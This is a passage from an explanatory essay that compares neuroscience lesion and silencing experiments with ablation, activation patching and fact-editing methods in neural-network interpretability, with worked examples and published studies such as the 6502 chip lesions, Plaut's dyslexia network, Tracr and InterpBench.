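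Tsokas and colleagues also removed PKMζ alone from adult mice. A week after training, PKMζ was at about 25% of its level in controls and PKCι/λ at about 400%, and the mice remembered the task. The test used only eight mice, so it could have missed a moderate impairment. Compensation evidently doesn't require growing up without the gene, so waiting until adulthood to remove it may not prevent compensation. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that fragments of mRNA from the cut gene trigger the response, as has been proposed for zebrafish. This would explain why antisense, which leaves the gene intact, doesn't trigger it.

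PKMζ now seems likely to play some role in memory, at least in the hippocampus. But the 2016 and 2026 papers come largely from the same group, so an independent repeat of the antisense experiment would be the most useful check.

### Ablating a trained component and training without it

Removing part of a trained network and removing it before training answer different questions.

| Question | Experiment on an animal | Experiment on a network |
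|---|---|---|
| What does the finished system rely on? | Silence cells briefly | Ablate a component after training |
| Can the finished system adjust to a loss? | Remove a gene in adulthood and wait | Ablate a component and continue training |
| Can the system develop the ability without the part? | Remove a gene from conception | Keep the component switched off throughout training |

A gene usually works in many cells, so switching off a single attention head is closer to a regional knockout than to a standard one. Networks can also adjust without training, as GPT-2's backup heads do within a single run.

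Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head*, carried out both kinds of removal. They trained transformers with two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward blocks. Each input contained two labelled images, followed by a third image of the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the model could not memorise them. It learned to find the matching image and copy its label, using induction heads in the second layer.

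Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time, then rose suddenly to 99.99%. In the finished network, removing the strongest induction head, Head 3, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other second-layer head had almost no effect. When Singh and colleagues instead left only one second-layer head on at a time, Head 3 reached about 98% and several of the others also did well. The small effects of removing single heads therefore don't show that most heads do nothing.

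They then trained eight new networks from the same initial weights, each with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off throughout. All eight learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network. The extra heads were therefore unnecessary for the ability, but they sped up learning. A knockout study that tested only adult performance would have missed this effect on learning speed.

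The heads also influenced one another's development. Head 1 was the third slowest to learn when trained alone but became the second strongest in the full network, so its usual role can't be predicted from how it develops alone.

### Clamping activations during training

Singh and colleagues call their method "artificial optogenetics" because it gives precise control over activity. They clamp activations, holding them at chosen values throughout training. The clamp lasts much longer than a flash of light in a trained animal. It can also supply part of the network in finished form, as if an animal were born with one circuit already mature.

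A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this is useful. Suppose a network succeeds when the product of three numbers, a, b and c, equals 1, and training reduces the error

L = ½(1 − abc)².

Training then changes a at a rate proportional to

bc(1 − abc).

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, because each number's progress depends on the other two. The error hardly falls at first, then drops suddenly once all three have grown. If b and c are clamped at 1, the rate for a is 1 − a, which starts at 0.9, and the gap shrinks smoothly with no plateau.

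Singh and colleagues looked for parts of the induction circuit that behave in this way. When they supplied a perfect match between images, so that the network only had to learn to copy the label, the error fell smoothly. When they supplied the copying instead, a short plateau remained, so the matching had to contain at least two interacting parts. They concluded that three parts produce the sudden improvement:

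- attending to the previous item and carrying its content forward,
- matching the current image to the earlier one,
- copying the label to the output.

These parts also explained differences in timing. More classes of image made the matching slower to learn, while more labels slowed the copying.

The researchers also tested copies of an ordinary network saved at successive stages of training. When they inserted a perfect match into each copy, the ability to copy labels seemed to appear suddenly, whereas under clamping it developed smoothly. In ordinary training, the copying part was held back until the other parts improved, and researchers could not discover this dependence by testing separate snapshots.

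The models were tiny and the task was artificial. A standard training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so it was practical to retrain the network many times.

### What matched training runs share

In a retraining experiment, the experimental unit is a whole training run. The best control is a second run with the same seeds, the numbers that start a program's random number generators. These give both runs the same initial weights and order of training examples. If the arithmetic is also repeatable, the runs match exactly until the intervention begins.

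Small programming choices can spoil this match. Building a network with one head fewer may shift the sequence of random numbers, so that every later part starts with different weights. Keeping the head and setting its output to zero avoids this. Using separate random number generators for the weights and the data also helps, because a change to one doesn't affect the other. Singh and colleagues used a separate seed for their data.

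In another of their experiments, they gave a new network the first layer of a trained one and trained only the second layer. The new network learned much faster when the donor had started from the same initial weights as the new network than when it had started from either of two other sets. All three donors had learned the task, but each stored information in its own arrangement. A control with a different seed can therefore differ in its internal organisation before the researcher removes anything.

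Even perfectly matched runs diverge after the intervention. At each step, training changes the weights w by

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ(wₜ),

where gₜ is the slope of the error on the current examples and η is the step size. Both runs receive the same examples, but their weights now differ, so the slopes differ too. A small gap d between them in one direction changes approximately as

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηk) dₜ,

where k is the curvature of the error in that direction. The gap shrinks if k is positive and not too large, and grows if k is negative. With ηk = −0.001, it grows by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 steps. Negative curvature is typical of the plateaus that come before a sudden improvement, so a small early change can alter when the improvement occurs and which heads take part.

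If the arithmetic is repeatable, the intervention causes this divergence, so it isn't a flaw in the control. The final difference is the exact total effect of that removal for that seed. It includes compensation by other components, so it doesn't isolate what the missing component would have done in the normal network. It may also differ for another seed. To estimate the typical effect, a researcher has to repeat the matched pair with many seeds and count each pair as one observation, however many prompts the two finished networks answer.

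## Lesion and patching experiments on systems whose workings are known

When a model's arithmetic is repeatable, researchers can measure the effect of an intervention exactly, but they may still explain it wrongly. No one can look up the right explanation for a brain or an ordinary language model, so some researchers have tried the same kinds of experiment on a computer chip, on small circuits and networks, and on transformers built to carry out a known program.

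### Disabling every transistor in a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form larger units such as adders, and these units carry out a program one instruction at a time. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 switching transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run commercial video games.

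Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulated chip. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied startup instead. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the game got as far as drawing its first image. Because the simulated chip is deterministic, each damaged run had an exactly matched control.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
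|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, including the 186 in the third row. Each transistor helps with a simple operation that any program might use. If Donkey Kong fails without a certain transistor and the other two games still start, that transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong alone under the conditions tested. The causal claim is true, but Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistor's function isn't specific to that game.

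An invented example shows how a general-purpose part can appear to belong to one game. Suppose game A has to add 5 and 3 as it starts, and game B has to add 4 and 1. The chip adds in binary, so 5 + 3 is 101 + 011 and 4 + 1 is 100 + 001. The rightmost column carries a 1 to the next column in the first sum but not in the second. Now suppose the wire for this carry gets stuck.

| State of the carry wire | Game A: 5 + 3 | Game B: 4 + 1 |
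|---|---|---|
| Working | 8 | 5 |
| Stuck at 0 | 6 (wrong) | 5 |
| Stuck at 1 | 8 | 7 (wrong) |

A researcher who sets the wire to 0 will find that only game A depends on it, while one who sets it to 1 will find that only game B does. Both measurements are exact, but they differ because the researchers chose different replacement values. Holland insisted that this choice is part of the definition of any effect.

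A better experiment on the same wire would measure the sum instead of whether the game starts. Switching the wire from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the answer whatever the two numbers are, and a researcher who saw this in a few dozen sums could guess that the wire carries a digit. Jonas and Kording similarly write that lesions would have told them more if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, or if they had controlled exactly which code it was running. Researchers who patch a language model already have much of this control because they choose both prompts.

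### Is the chip a fair test?

One objection is that a chip is too unlike a brain. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor, and a brain can reorganise after damage. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be cautious about generalising from the chip, but reply that many of the differences make the chip easier to study, so there is little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

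This reply is convincing about noise and variety, but less so about scale. Lesion studies usually remove thousands of neurons at once, and the closest equivalent would be to remove a whole functional unit of the console. Jonas and Kording agree that destroying the console's graphics chip might roughly separate one function from another, but they don't think that locating a function amounts to understanding it.

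A second objection is that a scientist with a better hypothesis would have done better. Jonas and Kording agree with this too, since they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. But they doubt that better hypotheses will be enough for neuroscience, because the number of possible theories of the brain is enormous and the data for choosing among them come from the same methods that failed on the chip. If the brain is complicated, guessing and testing may never arrive at the right theory.

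Still, the study tested what it calls the naive use of these methods. Its lesions were a search with no hypothesis about any transistor. The results are good evidence that a complete set of exact lesions won't produce a theory by itself, but they don't show that lesions are useless for testing an existing theory. In the invented example, a handful of sums would be enough to test the idea that the wire carries a digit.

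### Double dissociations without matching modules

Neuropsychologists rarely have a complete set of lesions, so they have relied heavily on double dissociations, in which two patients show opposite impairments. In *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) tested this reasoning on a circuit small enough to damage in every way they considered.

Chater and Ganis lesioned a circuit of seven logic gates that stores one bit of computer memory. In one mode, the circuit repeats each letter of a stream of a's and b's. In the other, it holds the last letter it received and ignores any that follow. The researchers cut each wire and damaged each gate in turn, which gave 30 lesions. Five stopped the circuit from repeating but not from holding, nine did the reverse, and 16 disrupted both.

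One half of the circuit controls whether new input gets in, the other half is a loop that stores a value, and both repeating and holding use both halves. The usual reasoning would wrongly infer a separate module for each task, and perhaps a switch that chooses between them. The five lesions that spared holding left the circuit unable to change back from b to a, which prevents it from repeating a stream but doesn't affect holding one letter.

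Chater and Ganis trace the error to the assumption that damage only reduces some resource in a module. A damaged AND gate can become any of several other gates. Two of these may give the wrong output for the same number of inputs but affect the two tasks quite differently.

### Plaut's lesioned network

In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut tested the same inference on a network that had learned its task. He studied deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people with brain damage may read "forest" as "tree". Most of these patients read concrete words better than abstract ones. A patient called PW read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract words. Another patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern, reading 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words correctly. This looks like evidence for two systems, one for each kind of word.

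The network came from earlier work by Plaut and Shallice. It read 40 short words, in pairs such as "rope" and "role" that differ by one letter, and it worked in three stages:

1. Units for the letters activated a layer of intermediate units, which in turn activated units for features of the word's meaning.
2. A set of "clean-up" units received the pattern of meaning and fed back into it, which pulled a rough pattern towards that of a word the network knew.
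3. The pattern of meaning activated units for the word's sounds.

Every part of this network handled both concrete and abstract words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made more use of the clean-up units, while abstract words depended more on the connections from the letters.

When Plaut removed connections at random between the letters and the intermediate units, the damage usually affected abstract words more. Removing clean-up connections at random usually affected concrete words more. But damage at either place sometimes produced the opposite pattern. Two copies of the network could lose the same number of connections from the same place, yet one could resemble PW and the other CAV.

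Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment with a simpler network. It had 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed 10% to 80% of one kind of connection. After damage to the connections from letters to meaning, most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. After damage to the connections among the meaning units, almost every copy did worse on concrete words. Plaut's most surprising result therefore appeared only when the connections from letters to meaning were damaged.

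Malharin and colleagues plot these results but don't count the copies in each group, and they treat any copy that did worse on concrete words as a case of the opposite impairment, however small the difference. The design may also cause some of the scatter. Each word has at most four letters, so only a few connections link it to any one feature of its meaning, and losing one can have a large effect.

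### How often chance produces opposite patients

A simple calculation shows how random variation can mislead. Suppose that damage at one place makes abstract words harder than concrete words on average, and that the difference varies from patient to patient along a bell curve. If the average difference is one standard deviation above zero, 16% of patients will find concrete words harder. Among 20 patients, the chance of at least one such reversal is

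1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Striking reversals are less common but not rare. In about 2.3% of patients, the difference will run in the opposite direction and be at least as large as the average patient's difference in the usual direction. Among 200 patients, there is a 99% chance of at least one such reversal, and that patient is the most likely to be written up as a case study. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, by Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett, describes a network with a single route and explains its apparent double dissociations the same way, as the two tails of a bell curve.

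The problem looks worse in small networks. In other 1990s simulations, networks learned a set of regular patterns and some exceptions. When the networks had few hidden units, losing one could change an output drastically, and damage produced dissociations in either direction. With many more hidden units, the exceptions were always lost first, so the double dissociations disappeared. Plaut's intermediate and clean-up layers had only ten units each, so some of his reversals may be due to the network's small size. The average difference between his two damage sites is better explained by how the network processes the two kinds of word.

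Plaut's results weaken the inference from dissociations to modules in two ways. First, two patients with opposite impairments may have damage in the same place. Second, even if damage at two places reliably has opposite effects, each place need not specialise in one kind of word. In Plaut's network, both kinds used both places, to different degrees. A reliable average difference is still good evidence that the places do different jobs, but we can't infer from it what those jobs are.

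Chater later concluded, similarly, that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for uncovering cognitive structure, but that a particular deficit can still be hard for a particular theory to explain. His example is patients who can read familiar words but struggle with invented ones, which is a problem for some network models of reading.

### Transformers compiled from a program

In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a program that turns an algorithm into the weights of a transformer, the type of network most language models use. Users write the algorithm in RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what attention heads and feed-forward blocks can do. Tracr calculates the weights directly, without training.

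Take a program that reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x. For the input "a x b x" the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled transformer needs two components:

- the feed-forward block of layer 1, which marks each token with a 1 if it is x and a 0 if it isn't,
- an attention head in layer 2, which attends equally to all the tokens so far and averages their marks.

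We can predict the result of any patch from this description. If a researcher replaces the layer-1 block's value at the second token with its value from a run on "a b b x", the mark there changes from 1 to 0, and the last answer should fall from 1/2 to 1/4. Patching the attention in layer 1 should have no effect, because the program doesn't use it. A search for the circuit should therefore return the block, the head, and the connections linking them to each other and to the input and output.

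In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr models to test ACDC, an automatic search that tries removing each connection and leaves it out if the output hardly changes. One model computed a fraction and the other reversed a list. ACDC recovered both circuits when it replaced the removed values with zero. This is encouraging, but Tracr models are unusually easy to search because most of their weights are zero and each variable in the program has its own dimensions in the residual stream. Zero also naturally represents the absence of information in a Tracr model, which it often doesn't in an ordinary one.

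### Networks trained to follow a program

InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, is a collection of small transformers meant to be more realistic. Its models get their weights from training, but the training forces them to use a known circuit.

1. The researchers choose a program, usually one from Tracr, and assign each of its variables to a component of a new transformer.
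2. They train the transformer to give the same answers as the program.
3. During training they also patch an assigned component with its value from another input. They work out what the program would answer if the matching variable had changed in the same way, and penalise the transformer for giving any other answer.
4. They patch components that have no assigned variable and penalise any change in the answer.

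The resulting weights look much more like an ordinary network's than Tracr's weights do. One model in the collection performs a version of the two-name task from the indirect-object study. Gupta and colleagues compared search methods on these models and found that ACDC was among the most accurate, and that attribution patching did better with integrated gradients than with a single gradient.

However, steps 3 and 4 use patching to create the right answer. Training defines the circuit by making patches to its components affect the output and patches to all other components harmless. InterpBench is therefore a good test of whether a fast or automatic search finds what careful patching would find, but it can't independently test whether patching itself gives the right explanation.

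The training also removes some of the difficulties of studying ordinary models. Step 4 discourages backup components like those in GPT-2, so a method that can't detect backups could still score well.

No one can check directly whether a good score on these models predicts success on ordinary ones, because the workings of ordinary models aren't known. Even success on one ordinary model doesn't guarantee success on another. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, exact patching of every connection did far worse on the names task in Qwen-2.5 than in GPT-2 small. Success on a compiled program is much weaker evidence about a method than failure, which is probably a reason to trust the method less elsewhere. Jonas and Kording hoped researchers would use failures on the chip in the same way.

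### Wrong effects, wrong parts and wrong interpretations

Researchers can get an explanation wrong in three ways, and exact control protects against only one of them.

Researchers may misjudge the size of an effect, as can happen with attribution patching or a comparison between groups of patients. In a network, they can correct the error by running the actual patch on enough prompts. InterpBench is best at exposing errors of this kind. Jonas and Kording's chip experiment had hardly any of them because they ran every lesion.

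A second danger is measuring an effect correctly but on the wrong part of the system. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the parts that researchers choose to patch, from single neurons to whole layers. A variable may correspond to a direction, which is a fixed combination of many neurons, and in that case no single neuron represents it.

Suppose that a network stores whether a subject is singular or plural as s and whether the sentence is in the present or the past as t, each with the value 1 or −1. It spreads them over two neurons,

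n₁ = s + t and n₂ = s − t.

Later layers compute s as (n₁ + n₂)/2 and t as (n₁ − n₂)/2. The original prompt has s = 1 and t = 1, so the neurons hold 2 and 0. The counterfactual prompt differs only in being plural (s = −1), so they hold 0 and −2. Patching n₁ alone sets both neurons to 0, and the later layers then compute s = 0 and t = 0. The patch has changed the value for tense, even though both prompts have the same tense. Changing the sum n₁ + n₂ to its counterfactual value while keeping the difference fixed gives s = −1 and t = 1, which match the counterfactual prompt.

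Both results were measured correctly, but the single neuron was the wrong unit to test, as a single transistor is the wrong unit for finding an adder. Researchers can test every neuron in turn, but they can't test every direction in activation space because there are infinitely many, and finding a useful one usually takes another trained model. Tracr and InterpBench rarely expose this problem because their designers put each variable in a known place, so researchers start with suitable units.

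Finally, researchers may measure the right effect on a suitable part and still describe it wrongly, as with the supposed module for holding a letter. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr to separate three questions about a system. For a cash register, the questions are what it computes (a sum), what procedure it uses (such as adding the units first and carrying to the tens), and which physical parts perform that procedure. A patching experiment bears most directly on the question about parts. Researchers often use its result to answer the question about procedure, which requires further evidence.

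Suppose a researcher tests the compiled program only on inputs of four tokens and looks at the last answer. Changing one token to x always raises that answer by 1/4, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the head adds 1/4 for every x. Every prediction on inputs of that length would still be correct. But the head computes an average, so with eight tokens each x adds only 1/8. Both descriptions involve the same block, head and connections, so a circuit search would get a perfect score whichever one the researcher believed.

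## Which neuroscience controls improve a patching study

Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head in a language model carries the name of a sentence's subject. The model completes "Anna thanked Peter after the concert. The person who said thank you was" with "Anna". The researcher trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 144 heads and chose the head whose classifier identified the subject's name most accurately. Replacing that head's output with its output from a prompt in which Clara thanks Peter moves the answer 40% of the way from "Anna" to "Clara", averaged over 200 prompts from one template.

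The claim about the head may be wrong even if the measurement is exact. Patching other heads might work just as well, or the head might carry something that only coincides with the subject's name in this template. Neuroscientists face similar doubts about brain areas, and six of their controls have useful counterparts in patching studies.

### Random components of the same size

When Ryan and colleagues destroyed a small part of the touch cortex, they also made similar lesions in visual areas of other mice, and those lesions did not affect the touch task. This control ruled out the possibility that any damage of that size would impair the mice. The equivalent in a network is to patch other heads, using the same prompts and token position. This keeps the researcher from concluding that the chosen head is special when many heads would have the same effect.

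Control heads should have as many weights as the chosen head, and patching them should change the residual stream by a similar amount. A patch that changes the residual stream ten times as much as another will often have a larger effect, whatever information it carries. Another control is to add a random vector with the same magnitude as the real change.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how much depends on making the comparison fair. They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. An earlier study had picked the 16 heads from which a classifier could best tell true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch did the same with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did far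 better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random ones often had no noticeable effect.

That result is weaker evidence for the chosen heads than it looks, because the same activations were used both to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors. Heads on which the classifier scored poorly may have received poor vectors. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the chosen heads made the model about as truthful as training across all the heads did, while keeping its answers informative. Many of the random sets did equally well, and even a single head could be enough. Of 24 heads picked at random and tested one at a time, five matched training across all the heads, and the classifier had not scored highly on any of them.

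A trained edit can give a head values that it never takes in normal use, so this result shows what a head can be made to do. Patching with a value from a real prompt is a narrower test, and random heads will probably pass it less often. Control heads should be treated the same way as the chosen head. If the researcher tries several token positions for the chosen head and reports the best, every control head should get the same number of attempts.

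In a model with 144 heads, the researcher can test all of them. In a larger model, testing 99 random heads is a reasonable start. If the chosen head were no different from these, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first.

### A second task that should not change

Mice without a certain receptor in hippocampal CA1 had poor spatial memory but learned nonspatial tasks normally, so general ill health was unlikely to explain the deficit. A patch can also harm a model generally, for example by putting later layers in an unusual state. Testing the patched model on a second task helps distinguish this harm from a specific effect.

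Here the second task could use the same first sentence, followed by "The person who received the thanks was". The right answer is "Peter" whether Anna or Clara thanked him. If the patch makes "Peter" much less likely, it has done more than replace the subject's name.

As with single dissociations in patients, the two tasks should be about equally difficult. Suppose the correct name leads by 2 logits in the first task and by 6 in the second. General damage that reduces both leads by 3 logits would change the answer only in the first task, so counting correct answers would make the damage look specific. Comparing the logit differences before and after the damage would show that both fell by the same amount.

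Researchers who edit models already use similar controls. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) inserted false facts into a model and checked whether each edit also changed the answers for similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris. If the model can still perform a second task after the patch, that rules out general damage, but, as with the lesioned networks in the previous section, it does not show that the head is a dedicated module.

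### Several counterfactual inputs

In the memory experiments described earlier, the mice that received no shocks controlled for the experience during which the tagged neurons had been active. A patching study can similarly vary the content of the replacement value by taking it from several prompts.

All the prompts in the original study have the form "X thanked Y", so the subject is also the first name in the sentence and the person who said thank you. Three different second prompts can separate these possibilities. The table shows which name each account predicts when the head's value from each second prompt is patched into the original prompt about Anna and Peter, assuming that the head alone determines the answer.

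| What the head carries | Value from "Clara thanked Peter" | Value from "Clara was thanked by Peter" | Value from "After Peter's concert, Anna thanked him" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the grammatical subject | Clara | Clara | Anna |
| First name in the sentence | Clara | Clara | Peter |
| Name of the person who gave thanks | Clara | Peter | Anna |
| Whether the subject is the first or second name | Anna | Anna | Peter |
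| Only that a name should come next | Anna | Anna | Anna |

In practice, other heads also affect the answer, so the researcher would look for a shift towards the predicted name. The original study used only the first column, where three accounts predict the same result.

Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with the two-name task. If a prompt introduces "John and Mary" and John then gives something away, the answer is "Mary", the second name. Making Mary the giver changes the answer to "John", the first name, so both the answer and its position change. Introducing "Mary and John" with Mary as the giver also changes the answer to "John" but keeps it in second place. A component that tracks only position will respond to the first change but not the second.

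Joshi and colleagues conclude from cases like these that, in general, a label applies to a component together with the set of contrasts used to test it. If the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones, a feature labelled "honesty" could equally be labelled "formality". Only texts that are honest but informal, or dishonest but formal, can distinguish the two.

### Supplying the name or keeping other parts working

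Choosing the content of a patch also helps distinguish instructive from permissive network components, a distinction Otchy and colleagues drew between brain areas. A head that supplies the name would be instructive. A permissive head's output would contain nothing about the current sentence, but later layers may still depend on it because they were trained while every head was working.

Consider an invented network with two heads. Head P outputs 10 on every prompt. Head S outputs 1 if the subject is Anna and −1 if it is Clara. Later layers combine them so that

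logit("Anna") − logit("Clara") = 4 × (P/10) × S.

The difference is therefore 4 on a prompt about Anna and −4 on one about Clara. Starting from the prompt about Anna, the interventions give these results.

| Intervention | On head P | On head S |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set to its average over both prompts | 4 | 0 |
| Replace with its value from the Clara prompt | 4 | −4 |

Setting either head to zero removes the model's preference, so zero ablation doesn't show which head supplies the name. Mean ablation works better in this example because P never varies. If P varied with sentence length, replacing it with its average could still disturb the answer, but replacing it with its value from a second prompt of equal length would not.

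A stricter test is whether the answer changes to the particular name in the second prompt, as it should if the head supplies the name. General damage might make "Anna" less likely, but it would rarely make "Clara" more likely when the patched value comes from a prompt about Clara and "David" more likely when it comes from one about David.

Even this result leaves part of the neuroscientific definition of "instructive" untested. Otchy and colleagues call an area instructive only if it supplies something that is not available elsewhere. A head could pass the test even if a second head carried the same name or an earlier component found the subject. It would be safe to say that the head passes on the name, but saying that it identifies the subject would require tests of its inputs.

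### Patching in both directions

Neuroscientists combine silencing with activation because each can miss a part that the other finds. The patching equivalent is to both insert the Clara value into the Anna prompt and restore the Anna value in the Clara prompt. A researcher who tests only one direction may dismiss a head that matters.

In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a third that predicts country names. In a narrow set of prompts, the first two may always be active together. Suppose the third neuron's activity is 0 with neither input, 0.9 with either one and 1.0 with both. Removing one input from a normal run lowers the activity by only 0.1, so a search for large effects could miss both inputs. Adding one input to a run in which both are inactive raises the activity by 0.9. More varied prompts would also help, because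 a text about rivers might activate the geographical neuron without the political one.

A network may also compensate for a removed attention head within the same run. Backup heads can make up about 70% of the removed head's contribution, according to work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

Mueller argues against accepting a few missed redundant parts in exchange for a quicker search. Networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the search could repeatedly miss those kinds and give a distorted picture of how the model works.

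Besides missing real causes because of redundancy, a patching study can infer a false cause by tracing a circuit step by step, as in the example of the hiker and the boulder. Suppose a neuron B can be 0, 1 or 2, and the model answers "Anna" whenever B is at least 1. Setting B to 0 changes the answer, so the answer depends on B. An attention head moves B between 1 and 2, so B depends on the head. But the head can't change the answer, because it never moves B below 1.

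According to Mueller, dependence does pass along a chain if every route from the first part to the last goes through the middle one, and the first part can produce every value the middle one can take. In the example, the head can never set B to 0, so the second condition fails. Mueller expects single neurons and heads to meet such conditions only rarely, because a network has so many routes around each of them. The whole running total after a layer is more likely to meet them, but it is too large to interpret easily. The researcher should therefore measure the head's effect on the answer directly, in addition to testing each link.

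### Fresh prompts

A researcher who patches all 144 heads for comparison and then switches the claim to whichever did best will exaggerate that head's effect. If no head had any effect on average, and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.02, the best of the 144 would still appear to move the answer by about 0.05. Testing the chosen head on new prompts removes the exaggeration, because the researcher didn't use those results to choose it.

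Neuroscientists who test many voxels face the same problem, and they can correct for the number of tests. Joshi and colleagues cite a well-known demonstration in which a scan of a dead salmon seemed to show brain activity until the researchers made this correction. Neuroscientists can also use one set of scans to choose a region and another to test it.

The fresh prompts also need different wording. Testing 200 sentences from one template is like running 200 trials on one mouse. New names, verbs and sentence structures would test whether the head handles subjects in general. Reporting each template separately would prevent one large set of similar prompts from dominating the average.

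Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) included a test of this kind in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They trained models to give wrong answers about which sport an athlete plays, using prompts that end with "plays the sport of", and then also asked multiple-choice questions about the same athletes. If only the answers to the first kind of prompt change, the training has altered one way of retrieving the fact, and the model may still have it.

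### Models trained from other seeds

A patching result from one trained network is like a result from one animal. It may be reliable for that network but still depend on the random seed used to set its initial weights. Repeating the study in networks trained from other seeds keeps researchers from presenting an accident of one training run as a fact about how such models work.

Networks with different initial weights can arrange the same information differently, so the attention head that performs a particular function usually has a different number in each. The researcher should repeat the whole search in each network, then test the head found there on fresh prompts. Neuroscientists similarly locate the cortical barrel for a particular whisker separately in every mouse.

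If all five networks tested contain a suitable head, the true share of networks that contain one could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). Training five large language models would be very expensive, so many researchers can do this only with small models and should limit their claims about large ones to the model they tested.

There is less evidence for this step than for the others. Joshi and colleagues discuss it in terms of transportability, the branch of causal inference that studies when an effect measured in one setting will hold in another. They note that interpretability researchers mostly haven't adopted its tools, and they don't test how often findings about heads carry over between seeds.

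### Locating a fact and editing it

The researcher could seemingly skip some of these steps by changing the head and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as planned. Many studies have used successful edits to confirm where a model stores information. Meng and colleagues, for example, used causal tracing (restoring clean activations after adding noise to the subject's name) to find the layers where GPT models recall facts and then changed facts by editing weights in those layers.

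Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results really predict where edits work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back when they restored the feed-forward blocks around a given layer, five at a time. They also used Meng and colleagues' method to insert a false answer by editing one layer, and repeated this at nine different layers. They scored each edit as

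(p after − p before) / (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or 0.99.

If editing works best where a fact is stored, layers with stronger tracing effects should have higher editing scores. At layer 6, where this model is usually edited, the correlation between tracing effect and editing score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores each kind of information could predict.

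| Information used to predict edit success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect alone | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most edits succeeded and there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five kinds of editing problem, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in these tests, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variation was still unexplained.

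Tracing was most useful, adding about 3 points, when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, as in tracing itself. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute, because each layer adds to a running total. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing is used to find which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing requires finding where a change to the weights will best alter the answer. For the invented head, the success or failure of an edit would therefore be only weak evidence for or against the claim.

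In later papers, Wang and Veitch used random heads to show that an edit can work almost perfectly in places with no special connection to the behaviour, and Guo and colleagues confirmed that tracing is a poor guide to editing but found that another way of locating components does help.

Guo and colleagues used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and several datasets, one of which links 1,567 athletes to their sports. They argue that methods that measure only the final answer tend to find the components that *extract* a fact and put it into words, since many facts share these components. They looked instead for the feed-forward blocks that add the sport to the model's internal description of the athlete. For the athletes, they trained classifiers to identify the sport from successive layers and picked the layers where this suddenly became easier. For a more general set of facts, they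 used path patching to find the blocks that feed the extraction components.

They then trained only the selected components to give new answers, and compared the results with those from training components chosen by tracing, random components with the same number of weights, and the whole model. Edits based on tracing were often no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worse. Edits to the fact-lookup blocks held up better when the questions changed to multiple choice, and when the researchers retrained the model on the original answers for half of the edited facts and then tested the other half.

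These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mostly tested whether an edit changes the answer at all. Edits at many locations can pass that test. An edit that survives rewording and retraining is harder to achieve, so it is stronger evidence about the location, provided that edits to matched random components fail the same test.

### What the results would support

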